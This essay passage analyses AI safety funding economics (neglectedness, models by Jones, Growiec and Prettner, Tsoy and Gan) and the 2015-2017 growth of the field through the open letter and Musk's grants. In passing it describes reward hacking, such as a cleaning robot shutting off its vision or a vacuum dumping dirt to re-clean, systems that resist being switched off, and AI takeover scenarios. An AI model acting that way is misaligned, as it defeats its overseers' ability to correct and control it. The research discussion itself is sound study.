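People who want to avoid that estimate often start from neglectedness, which is easier to observe. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by an organisation that gives career advice, explains how neglectedness fits with the other factors. It splits the good that an extra dollar does into three ratios:

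good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, and multiplying them cancels the middle terms. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 and Owen Cotton-Barratt devised the quantitative version in late 2014, a few months after Hawking and his co-authors made their complaint.

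On this definition, neglectedness depends only on how much people already spend. In 2014 an extra $17,500 would have increased the narrow safety field's budget by 1 per cent, but the budget of the National Science Foundation's main AI division by less than 0.01 per cent. If a 1 per cent increase did the same amount of good in both fields, the money would have done about 100 times as much good in safety.

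Neglect is a good sign that a problem deserves more effort only when people have bad reasons for neglecting it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which in some way causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, but one reason is that many scientists think the problem is extremely hard.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), takes this further. If all donors shared your values and knew what they were doing, they would move money to wherever it achieved most, until every funded cause offered the same return on the next dollar. The causes with no funding would be the worst ones. Real donors are less well informed, but if two causes look equally promising to you and others fund only one, that is some evidence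 that they know something you don't.

The usual argument for working on neglected causes also assumes diminishing returns: the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. The post questions whether this is always so. A campaign to change a law may achieve nothing until it has won over a majority, and a very small research field may likewise achieve little if nobody is available to check or build on anyone's work.

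AI researchers in 2014 had both good and bad reasons for neglecting the problem of how to control advanced machines. The sceptics on the AAAI panel knew a great deal about AI, so their doubts were evidence that early work would achieve little. But Bostrom thought that academics also stayed away for fear of resembling cranks, and that fear is not evidence about the value of the work. And no one could expect to earn much from research whose benefits would go to the whole world. The neglect was therefore a reason to examine the problem more closely, but a rather weak reason to fund work on it before doing so.

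The framework also helps with the dispute over narrow and broad counts. Most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours leaves this indirect work out of its neglectedness score and lowers the problem's tractability score instead. Someone who uses the narrow count of $1.75 million should likewise lower the tractability score. If mainstream work on reliable software was already solving part of the problem, doubling the narrow field would have solved less of what remained.

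80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources does about the same amount of good. Spending *r* dollars then produces *k* ln *r* of benefit, where *k* is a constant, and the next dollar produces *k*/*r*. Once *r* passes *k*, the next dollar produces less than a dollar of benefit, so the right budget is *k*. If *k* is proportional to the expected loss, the right budget is too, and principle 21 is correct when read literally. But this holds only for problems that are equally tractable, which was Soares's point.

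### Jones's estimate of what to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate the right budget. He first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, but a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic suggested a method. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones admits that few people believe 4 per cent was the ideal amount.

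If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive within the next twenty years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 per cent of GDP. The calculation includes only people alive today.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, so it sets an upper limit. To find out how much they should spend on measures that only partly work, Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on safety. At the end of a period there is a chance δ(*x*) that everyone dies, and it falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

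*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u* is the satisfaction from consumption, *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts the future. The best choice satisfies

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the value of the extra safety that the dollar buys. Jones rearranges this to give the share of income, *s*, that should go to safety:

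*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

The last term, *v*, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, *v* is about 180. The risk is δ, and the effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1 per cent for δ, the right side is 1.8 per cent.

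Jones's main results depend on how the risk responds to much larger sums. He assumes that half of the 1 per cent risk would remain however much was spent, that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and that the danger arrives after ten years. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending on safety in his model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. The table shows how this result changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

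| Change from the main case | Recommended spending per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending does not always justify a larger budget. At 80 per cent, the recommended share is lower than in the main case because less money is enough.

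Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The average recommendation was 8.1 per cent of GDP, and 65 per cent of the runs called for at least 1 per cent. But a third of them called for nothing at all. In his approximation this happens when

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1 per cent, it would fall below 1 and the best budget would be zero.

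These recommendations are too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The draft appears to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. Including all ten years of costs removes *T* from the condition above and makes the product in the main case 0.3. The optimal spending in the model is then zero, both in the main case and in most of the random runs.

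The correction still allows large budgets. It divides the value of life by ten relative to the cost, so the 8.3 per cent of GDP that Jones calculated for a 0.5 per cent risk becomes the right amount for a 5 per cent risk, which was the median AI researcher's estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction. A person who accepts that estimate and Jones's assumptions about effectiveness should therefore still support spending on that scale, but someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should not, unless they think the money would be more effective than Jones assumed.

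### What $1.75 million had to achieve

The same prices provide a simple test for the narrow safety field of 2014:

$1.75 million / $3.2 quadrillion ≈ 1 / 1.8 billion

The money paid for itself if it lowered the chance of every American dying by about one in two billion. To do the same, a budget as large as that of the National Science Foundation's AI division would have needed to lower the chance by one in 17 million, and $100 billion by one in 32,000. Counting people in other countries would make the required reductions smaller.

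With stakes this large, almost any sum looks too small. The test is therefore a poor way to choose between projects, because a mediocre institute passes it nearly as easily as an excellent one. Passing also shows only that the money did more good than its owners would have gained by spending it on themselves. The same money might have saved more lives through vaccination, and in the 2014 argument *C* includes whatever else the money could have achieved.

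Whether the field passed depends on how effective its first dollars were, and plausible assumptions about that differ enormously. Under the assumptions of Jones's main case, $1.75 million lowers the risk by about one part in 4.5 billion and fails the test. By contrast, the lowest tractability score in 80,000 Hours' system is for a problem where doubling the effort solves 0.01 per cent of what remains. For a 1 per cent risk, that is a reduction of one part in a million, so an extra $1.75 million would have passed the test by a factor of about 1,800.

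The two answers assume the same risk and the same value of life, but they differ by a factor of about 4,500 because they use different curves to link money to safety. On Jones's curve, the first million dollars buys hardly more safety than the thousandth million. With logarithmic returns, money spent while a field is tiny buys far more safety than money spent later. Logarithmic returns seem closer to the truth for a field of perhaps ten people, who could choose from many untouched problems. But much of their technical work turned out to have little bearing on later systems, and nobody can observe a change of one part in a million in the chance of extinction.

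Research can also help companies build more capable systems sooner, as the work on learning from human preferences did, and so increase the danger. If a project raises the risk by one part in two billion, the same arithmetic gives an equally strong reason not to do it. Because the threshold is so low, knowing whether a project helps or harms matters more than knowing by how much.

Anyone who thinks the field was too small in 2014 needs to show that one more researcher would have actually reduced the risk of extinction. Arguing that extinction would be terrible adds little, because hardly anyone disputes it.

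### How much risk the benefits would justify

The 2014 article said that AI could also be the best thing ever to happen to humanity, so a full account of the stakes has to include what people would lose if it came late or never. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster growth.

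They break the probability of disaster into four steps: *p*₁ that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does all economically valuable tasks better than people; *p*₂ that it then takes over the main decisions; *p*₃ that its goals conflict with human welfare; and *p*₄ that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them when they later go wrong. The total is

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

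If each step has an even chance, the total is 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner treat such numbers only as illustrations and look for the highest risk that would be worth taking.

The planner compares a world where people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year with one where AI takes over and the economy grows much faster, provided that people survive. The comparison depends mainly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total welfare can never exceed a fixed limit. The table gives the results for growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

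| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after the takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(One sentence in the paper gives the figure for θ = 1.5 as 0.0028 per cent, but this is a slip for 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent.)

Most estimates of how individuals behave put θ above 1, so Growiec and Prettner prefer the lower rows and conclude that there is an "alarming underinvestment" in AI safety research. Their low figures are a strong reason not to build a dangerous machine in the first place, but a weaker reason to increase the research budget, because the planner is asked what to pay to eliminate the risk, and no research programme is guaranteed to do that. Underinvestment follows only if research would reduce the risk enough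 to justify its cost, which again depends on how effective the research is.

The typical AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent falls between the limits for θ = 1 and θ = 1.5. Two people who accept that estimate and agree about how fast the economy would grow could still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they differ on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich. Growiec and Prettner warn that economists have little experience of applying θ to the survival of humanity, since they usually estimate it from much smaller choices.

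Longer lives change the calculation more than wealth does. In an earlier paper, Jones asked what one-off risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for growth of 10 per cent a year, and found, surprisingly, that quite large risks can be worthwhile if AI also reduces mortality. This is because extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not lose its value in the same way. Counting only expected years, a person with 40 years left to live, who would have 80 if AI went well, would break even at a 50 per cent risk of immediate death. If AI would add just one year, the break-even risk would be about 2.4 per cent.

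This reasoning suits people who care only about those alive now. Extinction would prevent future generations from existing, and they wouldn't benefit from longer lives for people who died before they were born. Giving future generations much weight therefore lowers the acceptable risk considerably, unless they would be able to live longer too.

Delaying AI can be judged in the same way. If advanced AI would prevent 300,000 American deaths a year, postponing it by a year would be worthwhile only if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by at least about one part in 1,100. That reduction is about 1.7 million times as large as the one needed to justify $1.75 million of research. A person can therefore believe that the world should have spent much more on safety in 2014 and still oppose slowing AI down. Jones mentions work in which Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that it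 may be best to speed growth up, to get through a dangerous period sooner.

Safety research can proceed alongside work on capabilities without delaying anything, so Horvitz's concern about patients who die waiting for useful AI applies much more to pauses and strict regulation than to grants for safety research. It would also apply to safety research if that research took talent or computing power away from medical uses.

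### Why markets may supply too little safety

Companies may not pay for safety themselves, even when it is worth so much, because a company bears the whole cost of its precautions while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Consider a hypothetical laboratory whose 5,000 staff care only about their own survival. At the usual value of $10 million per life, their lives are worth $50 billion, so they would spend $1.75 million only if it lowered the risk by at least one part in about 29,000. For the United States as a whole, a reduction of one part in 1.8 billion would be enough to justify the same spending.

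Jones says that AI laboratories' actions have huge effects on others, and that without intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Growiec and Prettner write that the few people who decide whether to release a dangerous system may be unusually willing to take risks, or may feel that competition leaves them no choice.

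Customers give companies some reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots use it to answer customers. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

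Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each wants an advantage over its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the value it creates. Suppose $1 million of safety training would be worth $300,000 to each of five agencies, or $1.5 million in total. The training is worth doing, but if the provider can recover only half of that value in higher fees, it would lose $250,000 and so does not do it. The agencies would be willing to make up the difference if they negotiated together, but each negotiates alone.

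In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, though very strict ones may drive the provider out of the market. The model covers errors such as toxic language and bad advice but explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Incentives to prevent catastrophes are likely to be weaker, because the threat of losing customers applies less. An agency loses customers when its chatbot misbehaves, but extinction would leave no customers to switch, and most victims of a lesser global disaster would have no contract with the company responsible.

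### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

By 2026 computing power was often the scarce resource in a leading laboratory, which could use it to build better models, make them safer or serve customers. Gan models this choice in a paper dated November 2026. The modelled laboratory starts by giving 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. It takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. During that time it has a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

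Now suppose the laboratory can ask customers to give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, about two months' worth. If it uses the freed computing power to hold safety research at a constant 14.8 per cent of the total, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. For the same loss of services, the chance falls to 51 per cent if the laboratory starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and cuts the share to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability. Starting high works better because early safety knowledge reduces all the later danger, and customers lose less while the models are still relatively weak. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, a similar plan lowers it to 14 per cent.

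These results count against any fixed ratio of safety work to capabilities work. OpenAI's 20 per cent and Bengio's one-third would both be too low at the beginning and too high near the end.

The laboratory could also take the computing power from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it delays everything the finished system would offer customers. In the model, halving capability research's share of computing power extends the 18 months by only about four months, partly because the total keeps growing.

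Whether customers lose less when computing power comes from their services or from capability research depends on how much they could use once the research is finished. If they could then use more than about 64 per cent of the laboratory's computing power, finishing early is valuable to them and they should give up services now. If they could use less, capability research should contribute too. Gan also finds that when capability research already takes more than 64 per cent of the total, drawing on it is better for customers however much they could use later. At least 73 per cent of one leading laboratory's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts, which suggests that it could slow its capability research with fairly little loss to them.

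All of these results, like Jones's, depend on an assumption about how effective safety work is. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, and describes the results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate. Even if the assumption is right, the best plan for the lower starting risk leaves a 14 per cent chance of permanently losing control. If losing control meant extinction, that would be 50 times the risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept with θ at 1.5.

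## What researchers and funders did from 2015 to 2017

Within nine months of the 2014 article, many of the best-known people in AI had signed a letter calling for more research on making AI safe and beneficial, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had promised $10 million to fund some of it. Spending by the narrow safety field nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016. It is less clear how many signers were worried about loss of control, or how much of the growth came from the calls for more research.

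### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economy, on law and ethics, and on how and when people might create human-level AI. Bostrom, Selman and Musk spoke in a fourth session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" To encourage candour, the organisers barred journalists and required the speaker's permission to share a talk. The group photograph shows about 80 people.

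Only one of the 2014 article's four authors worked on AI, but AI researchers helped to organise the conference. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, sat on the organising committee with Russell, Tegmark, Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind. According to an article on Pressenza, most of the AI researchers who attended guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. They had come by invitation to discuss the subject, so their guesses are not a representative sample of the field's.

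Within a week, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signers recommended more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They called this research timely and said people could start on concrete parts of it immediately, which is the third premise of the 2014 argument.

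The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Its sentence about civilisation being a product of human intelligence comes almost word for word from the 2014 article. The drafters kept the article's hope of ending disease and poverty but left out its warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history.

Most of the detail is in an attached document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which the AAAI's magazine later published. It divides the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term list includes economics (which jobs machines will take over, and when), law (who is liable when a driverless car crashes) and autonomous weapons. For computer science, both lists have the same four headings.

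| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proving that a system stays safe after it rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Finding specifications that lead to unwanted behaviour | Systems that learn what people value |
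| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Removing flaws that attackers exploit | Containers for systems that might behave badly |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Passing control safely between a car and its driver | Systems that do not resist being switched off |

Russell and his co-authors explained why verification is not enough. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. If it can empty its container, it will satisfy ψ by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

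Russell and colleagues compared long-term research to home insurance. A modest premium makes sense if the house has a non-negligible chance of burning down, and few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of human-level AI is negligible. But an insurer has to pay after a fire, while research may produce nothing useful. The comparison supports the claim about stakes but assumes that the research will work, which Ng and Brooks doubted.

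Superintelligence comes last on the long-term list, where the three men quote the AAAI panel and Horvitz's plan for the Stanford study in support. They also strongly rejected the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI".

### What a signature meant

On 11 January, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signers, most of them AI scientists or safety researchers. Hundreds more people signed in the next few days, including the journalist who covered the letter for Gizmodo. The letter had nearly 7,000 signers by the time the document appeared in the magazine, and later passed 8,000. The counter on the letter's page now shows 11,251.

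These totals are weak evidence of expert opinion, because anyone could sign. The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses and removes spam and duplicates, but it does not ask what a signer knows about AI.

The list of prominent signers is more informative. It includes Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and three former presidents, Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning. Their signatures show that leaders of the field were willing to support safety research publicly.

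Signing the letter did not show what kind of safety research a person supported. LeCun thought there was plenty of time, and Etzioni, who also signed, later used his poll to argue that few experts saw AI as a threat. Neither man was being inconsistent, because someone who cared only about reliable driverless cars could agree with every word of the letter. Its mild wording was probably one reason so many eminent people signed.

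That August, GiveWell said it could not tell how far the letter's signers meant to endorse research on loss of control, but argued that there was reason for concern either way. If they did mean to endorse it, people who understood AI thought the problem worth working on, so others should take it more seriously. If they did not, they had signed a letter that linked to a discussion of the problem without publicly disowning that part. To GiveWell, this suggested that the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so, which was itself a reason to prepare.

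The signers could have eased concern by explaining publicly that they had studied loss of control and saw no need for research on it, but GiveWell had not seen them do so. Because such an explanation would have been reassuring, the argument was not quite rigged to raise concern whatever the facts turned out to be.

The two halves of the argument support different premises, though. A real endorsement would be evidence that the danger is serious, but mere inattention would be evidence only that few qualified people had looked into it. Inattention is worrying only to someone who already has other reasons to think the danger plausible. Astronomers pay little attention to astrology, for example, and that is no reason to worry about it. GiveWell did have other reasons, but it could not have drawn them from the signatures.

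GiveWell also read too much into the signers' silence. People who sign a letter covering a dozen topics rarely publish their doubts about one of them. Some signers did address the question. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that year that loss of control deserved study but that nearer problems should come first.

The best evidence of what researchers meant by signing the letter comes from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. Respondents supported safety research in general much more strongly than work on Russell's problem. Most of them may not have signed the letter, but if the signers had similar views, many supported safety research broadly without giving priority to loss of control.

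### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced his gift on 15 January, four days after CSER's notice of the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them. Whatever the signers had meant, their names helped release more money than the narrow field had spent the previous year. Musk was not a neutral reader of the list, because he already advised CSER, had just spoken at the conference, and had recommended Bostrom's book to his Twitter followers the previous August.

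The Future of Life Institute offered about $6 million of the money in an open competition. That March, it reported that it had received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, and had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The requests totaled about 17 times the money available and 57 times what the narrow field had spent in 2014.

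Those requests show that many academics were willing to work on the subject if funded, but they don't show that there was $100 million worth of good research to fund. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the first round had significantly fewer very strong proposals than the reviewers' estimates had implied. The Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that GiveWell then helped to run, added $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal the panel had ranked among the strongest. In 2015 the field was short of strong proposals as well as money, which fits Ord's view that it first needed to train more people.

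On 1 July the institute named 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years. It later put the total at $6.5 million. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Four others, totalling about $450,000, paid for conferences and teaching. That left about $5 million for 32 projects, or roughly $160,000 each.

Project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* show how varied the work was:

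- Owain Evans wanted machines to infer people's preferences from their choices even when those people procrastinate or plan badly, since existing methods assumed that everyone chooses perfectly.
- Paul Christiano studied systems that do what a human operator would have told them to do, without having to ask each time.
- Dietterich worked on "unknown unknowns", so that a system in a situation its designers had not foreseen would act cautiously and ask for help.
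- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI built simplified models of superintelligent systems that let people correct them.
- Seth Baum mapped the steps by which people might build a superintelligence, to estimate which precautions would help most.

The institute also funded work on jobs and legal liability, and paid $136,000 for work on keeping weapons under "meaningful human control". The competition thus followed the letter's broad agenda, and only some of the money went to the problem that the 2014 article had stressed.

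GiveWell was pleased with the winners but found weaknesses in the process. The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made applying less worthwhile for established groups. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. GiveWell thought this might be partly why deep learning, the fastest-advancing branch of AI, was under-represented, as it had been in 2014.

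Almost two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the competition's grants. Four projects seemed especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and probably would not have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway, and some of six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead too. The winners reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or took part in 87 workshops.

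Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that academics would relabel their existing research as AI safety without changing it. If they did, a count of grants or organisations would overstate the amount of new work. The review doesn't report how often this happened, and it leaves most projects unnamed to protect their reputations.

The assessors were close to the people they assessed, which makes the review's criticisms more believable than its praise. The institute's staff checked GiveWell's account before publication. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition from Oxford and wrote the research priorities with Russell and Tegmark, had joined Open Philanthropy by the time of the review.

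### Where the new money went

Farquhar estimated for AI Impacts that the narrow field spent $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called that a very loose guess. The table shows, in millions of dollars, where he thought the increase came from.

| Who did the work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
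| Future of Humanity Institute | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Winners of the 2015 grants | 0 | 0.13 | 2.29 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes, up from a handful two years earlier. But they spent an average of only about $130,000 a year each, and many were one university team with one grant.

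The rise in spending probably exaggerates the rise in research. Farquhar assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing. At that price, the three companies' $1.6 million paid for about five full-time researchers. Several had moved from MIRI, FHI or the Future of Life Institute. A researcher who moved from a poorly funded charity to OpenAI could cost ten times as much in these figures without doing more work. The breakdown for 2017 also includes $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills and does little AI research.

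Work on strategy and policy grew by only about 20 per cent in 2016. Farquhar thought this was because the training such work requires is harder to specify, and he worried that governments would lack guidance as a result. He also warned that the university grants would all end in 2018. In 2018 the institute gave another $2 million of Musk's money to ten projects, which Conn (2018) announced in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*.

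### Company teams and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The company researchers mattered more than one would expect from their number, because they worked beside the people building the most capable systems. At the end of 2016, DeepMind had the largest of the three teams, while OpenAI and Google Brain each had about one full-time safety researcher. Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others had founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Musk and Sutskever had both attended the Puerto Rico conference, so their response to the danger included starting a new competitor in capabilities research. The safety figures don't account for any risk this added.

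In June 2016 Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and three colleagues from Google Brain and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from the poor design of real AI systems. They chose five problems that researchers could study with the machine learning of the time, and used a cleaning robot in most of their examples.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
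|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Shut off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out something valuable because its owner cannot check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new ways to clean |
| Distributional shift | Use methods in an office that it learned on a factory floor |

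Several of the ideas were already familiar. The robot that shuts off its vision resembles the vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt, and Bostrom's book describes many machines that follow their instructions too literally. But Amodei and his colleagues started from existing learning systems and proposed experiments on them. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence.

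This made it much easier for researchers to enter the field. A doctoral student could train a simulated robot, measure how often it broke things and publish the result at an ordinary machine learning conference, without taking any position on an intelligence explosion. This also answered one part of Ng's objection, that he did not know how to work on the problem productively.

One drawback of the practical framing is that a method that stops a small robot from breaking vases may fail on a system more capable than its supervisors. Scalable oversight comes closest of the five problems to that difficulty, since it deals with tasks that people cannot fully check. The framing also made it easier to relabel ordinary reliability work as safety research. In early 2017, MIRI's mathematical programme was still the largest coherent research project in the field, and Farquhar was calling for more senior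 academics to take up the new agenda.

The Musk grants contributed indirectly. Amodei had helped judge the competition, Christiano had won a grant, and Steinhardt had organised a workshop at a leading machine learning conference that summer with the programme's support. Amodei and Christiano also worked together on the 2017 method of learning from human comparisons.

### Open Philanthropy and the Berkeley centre

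Open Philanthropy, which had been a junior partner in Musk's competition, recommended a much larger grant of its own in 2016. The grant provided $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, headed by Russell. This averaged about $1.1 million a year, nearly two-thirds of what the whole narrow field had spent in 2014.

Open Philanthropy wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it. A university centre can train doctoral students for years, which short grants cannot do. But the centre was slow to start, and Farquhar expected it to spend only about $0.5 million in 2017. By then Russell, one of the four men who had complained about the shortage of research, was running one of the field's best-funded groups. He had been raising the question for two decades, so his position does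 not show that the complaint was self-serving.

### Did the calls for research cause the growth?

The article in April 2014, Bostrom's book that summer, Musk's gift the following January and rapid progress in deep learning throughout all came early enough to have caused this activity. The evidence is weakest for the article. When it appeared, the Future of Life Institute already existed and Horvitz had begun planning the Stanford study. GiveWell had spoken to Russell about the risks of advanced AI in February 2014, and Amodei and Steinhardt had discussed strategy with MIRI in 2013. GiveWell's 2015 overview lists 33 sources, including Bostrom's book and the open letter but not the article.

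Russell and Tegmark did far more through their later work than through the article. They helped plan the conference and wrote the research document with Dewey, and Tegmark's institute ran the competition. The article is best seen as an early product of the campaign that led to the growth.

Farquhar dated the field's rapid growth from the publication of *Superintelligence*, but timing alone doesn't show that the book caused it. Musk recommended the book before he gave his money, and GiveWell advised readers new to the subject to start with it, which is more specific evidence of its influence. Neither fact shows what would have happened without the book, because Musk had friends in the field and GiveWell's co-founder Karnofsky had been writing about MIRI's arguments since 2012.

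Musk's money is easier to trace. The 2015 grants account for about two-thirds of the increase in spending in 2016, and companies for about a quarter. But spending had already nearly doubled in 2015, when the grant winners had spent almost none of it. Without the grants, the 2016 total would have been about $4.3 million, still 2.4 times the 2014 figure. This subtraction could overstate the grants' effect, because some winners would have found other funding, or understate it, because the publicity may have encouraged spending by companies and donors that received none of the money.

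Progress in deep learning is the most general explanation. It gave companies a reason to hire AI researchers of every kind and made human-level AI seem less remote. Selman said advances in machine vision and hearing had changed his colleagues' minds. The boom may even explain most of the growth. CB Insights estimated that investment in AI startups rose eightfold between 2012 and 2016. If it rose at a steady rate, it grew about 2.8 times in the last two of those years. The narrow safety field grew 3.75 times, only about a third more.

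A boom in AI does not by itself make anyone spend money on safety. Investment in AI was already rising quickly before 2014, while the narrow field was still tiny. The boom probably created a large audience and a great deal of money, and a small group of persistent people directed some of both towards safety. If so, the field's growth depended on both the boom and the campaign, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage each one caused.

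In one case the link between a call and a funder's decision is fairly clear. Open Philanthropy believed the open letter was part of the reason Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, contacted Russell. Russell then argued that an NSF call for proposals should include wording like that of the Musk competition. Open Philanthropy also thought the publicity might have contributed to a military programme on explainable AI, but had no specific information to support this.

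It is possible to get better evidence. If the calls drove the growth, safety research should have spread first among people who knew the organisers, and more slowly in countries where deep learning was advancing just as fast but few had read Bostrom. If deep learning drove it, the timing should be similar in both groups. Researchers' publications from before 2015 would show who had changed subject and who had only relabelled their existing work. The effect of the money is the easiest to test, because the panel ranked its applicants. Applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost were probably much alike, so a difference in how much safety research they did afterwards would be mostly due to the grants. If the institute kept the rankings, someone could still make the comparison.

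## How far the effort has grown and whether it addresses the risk

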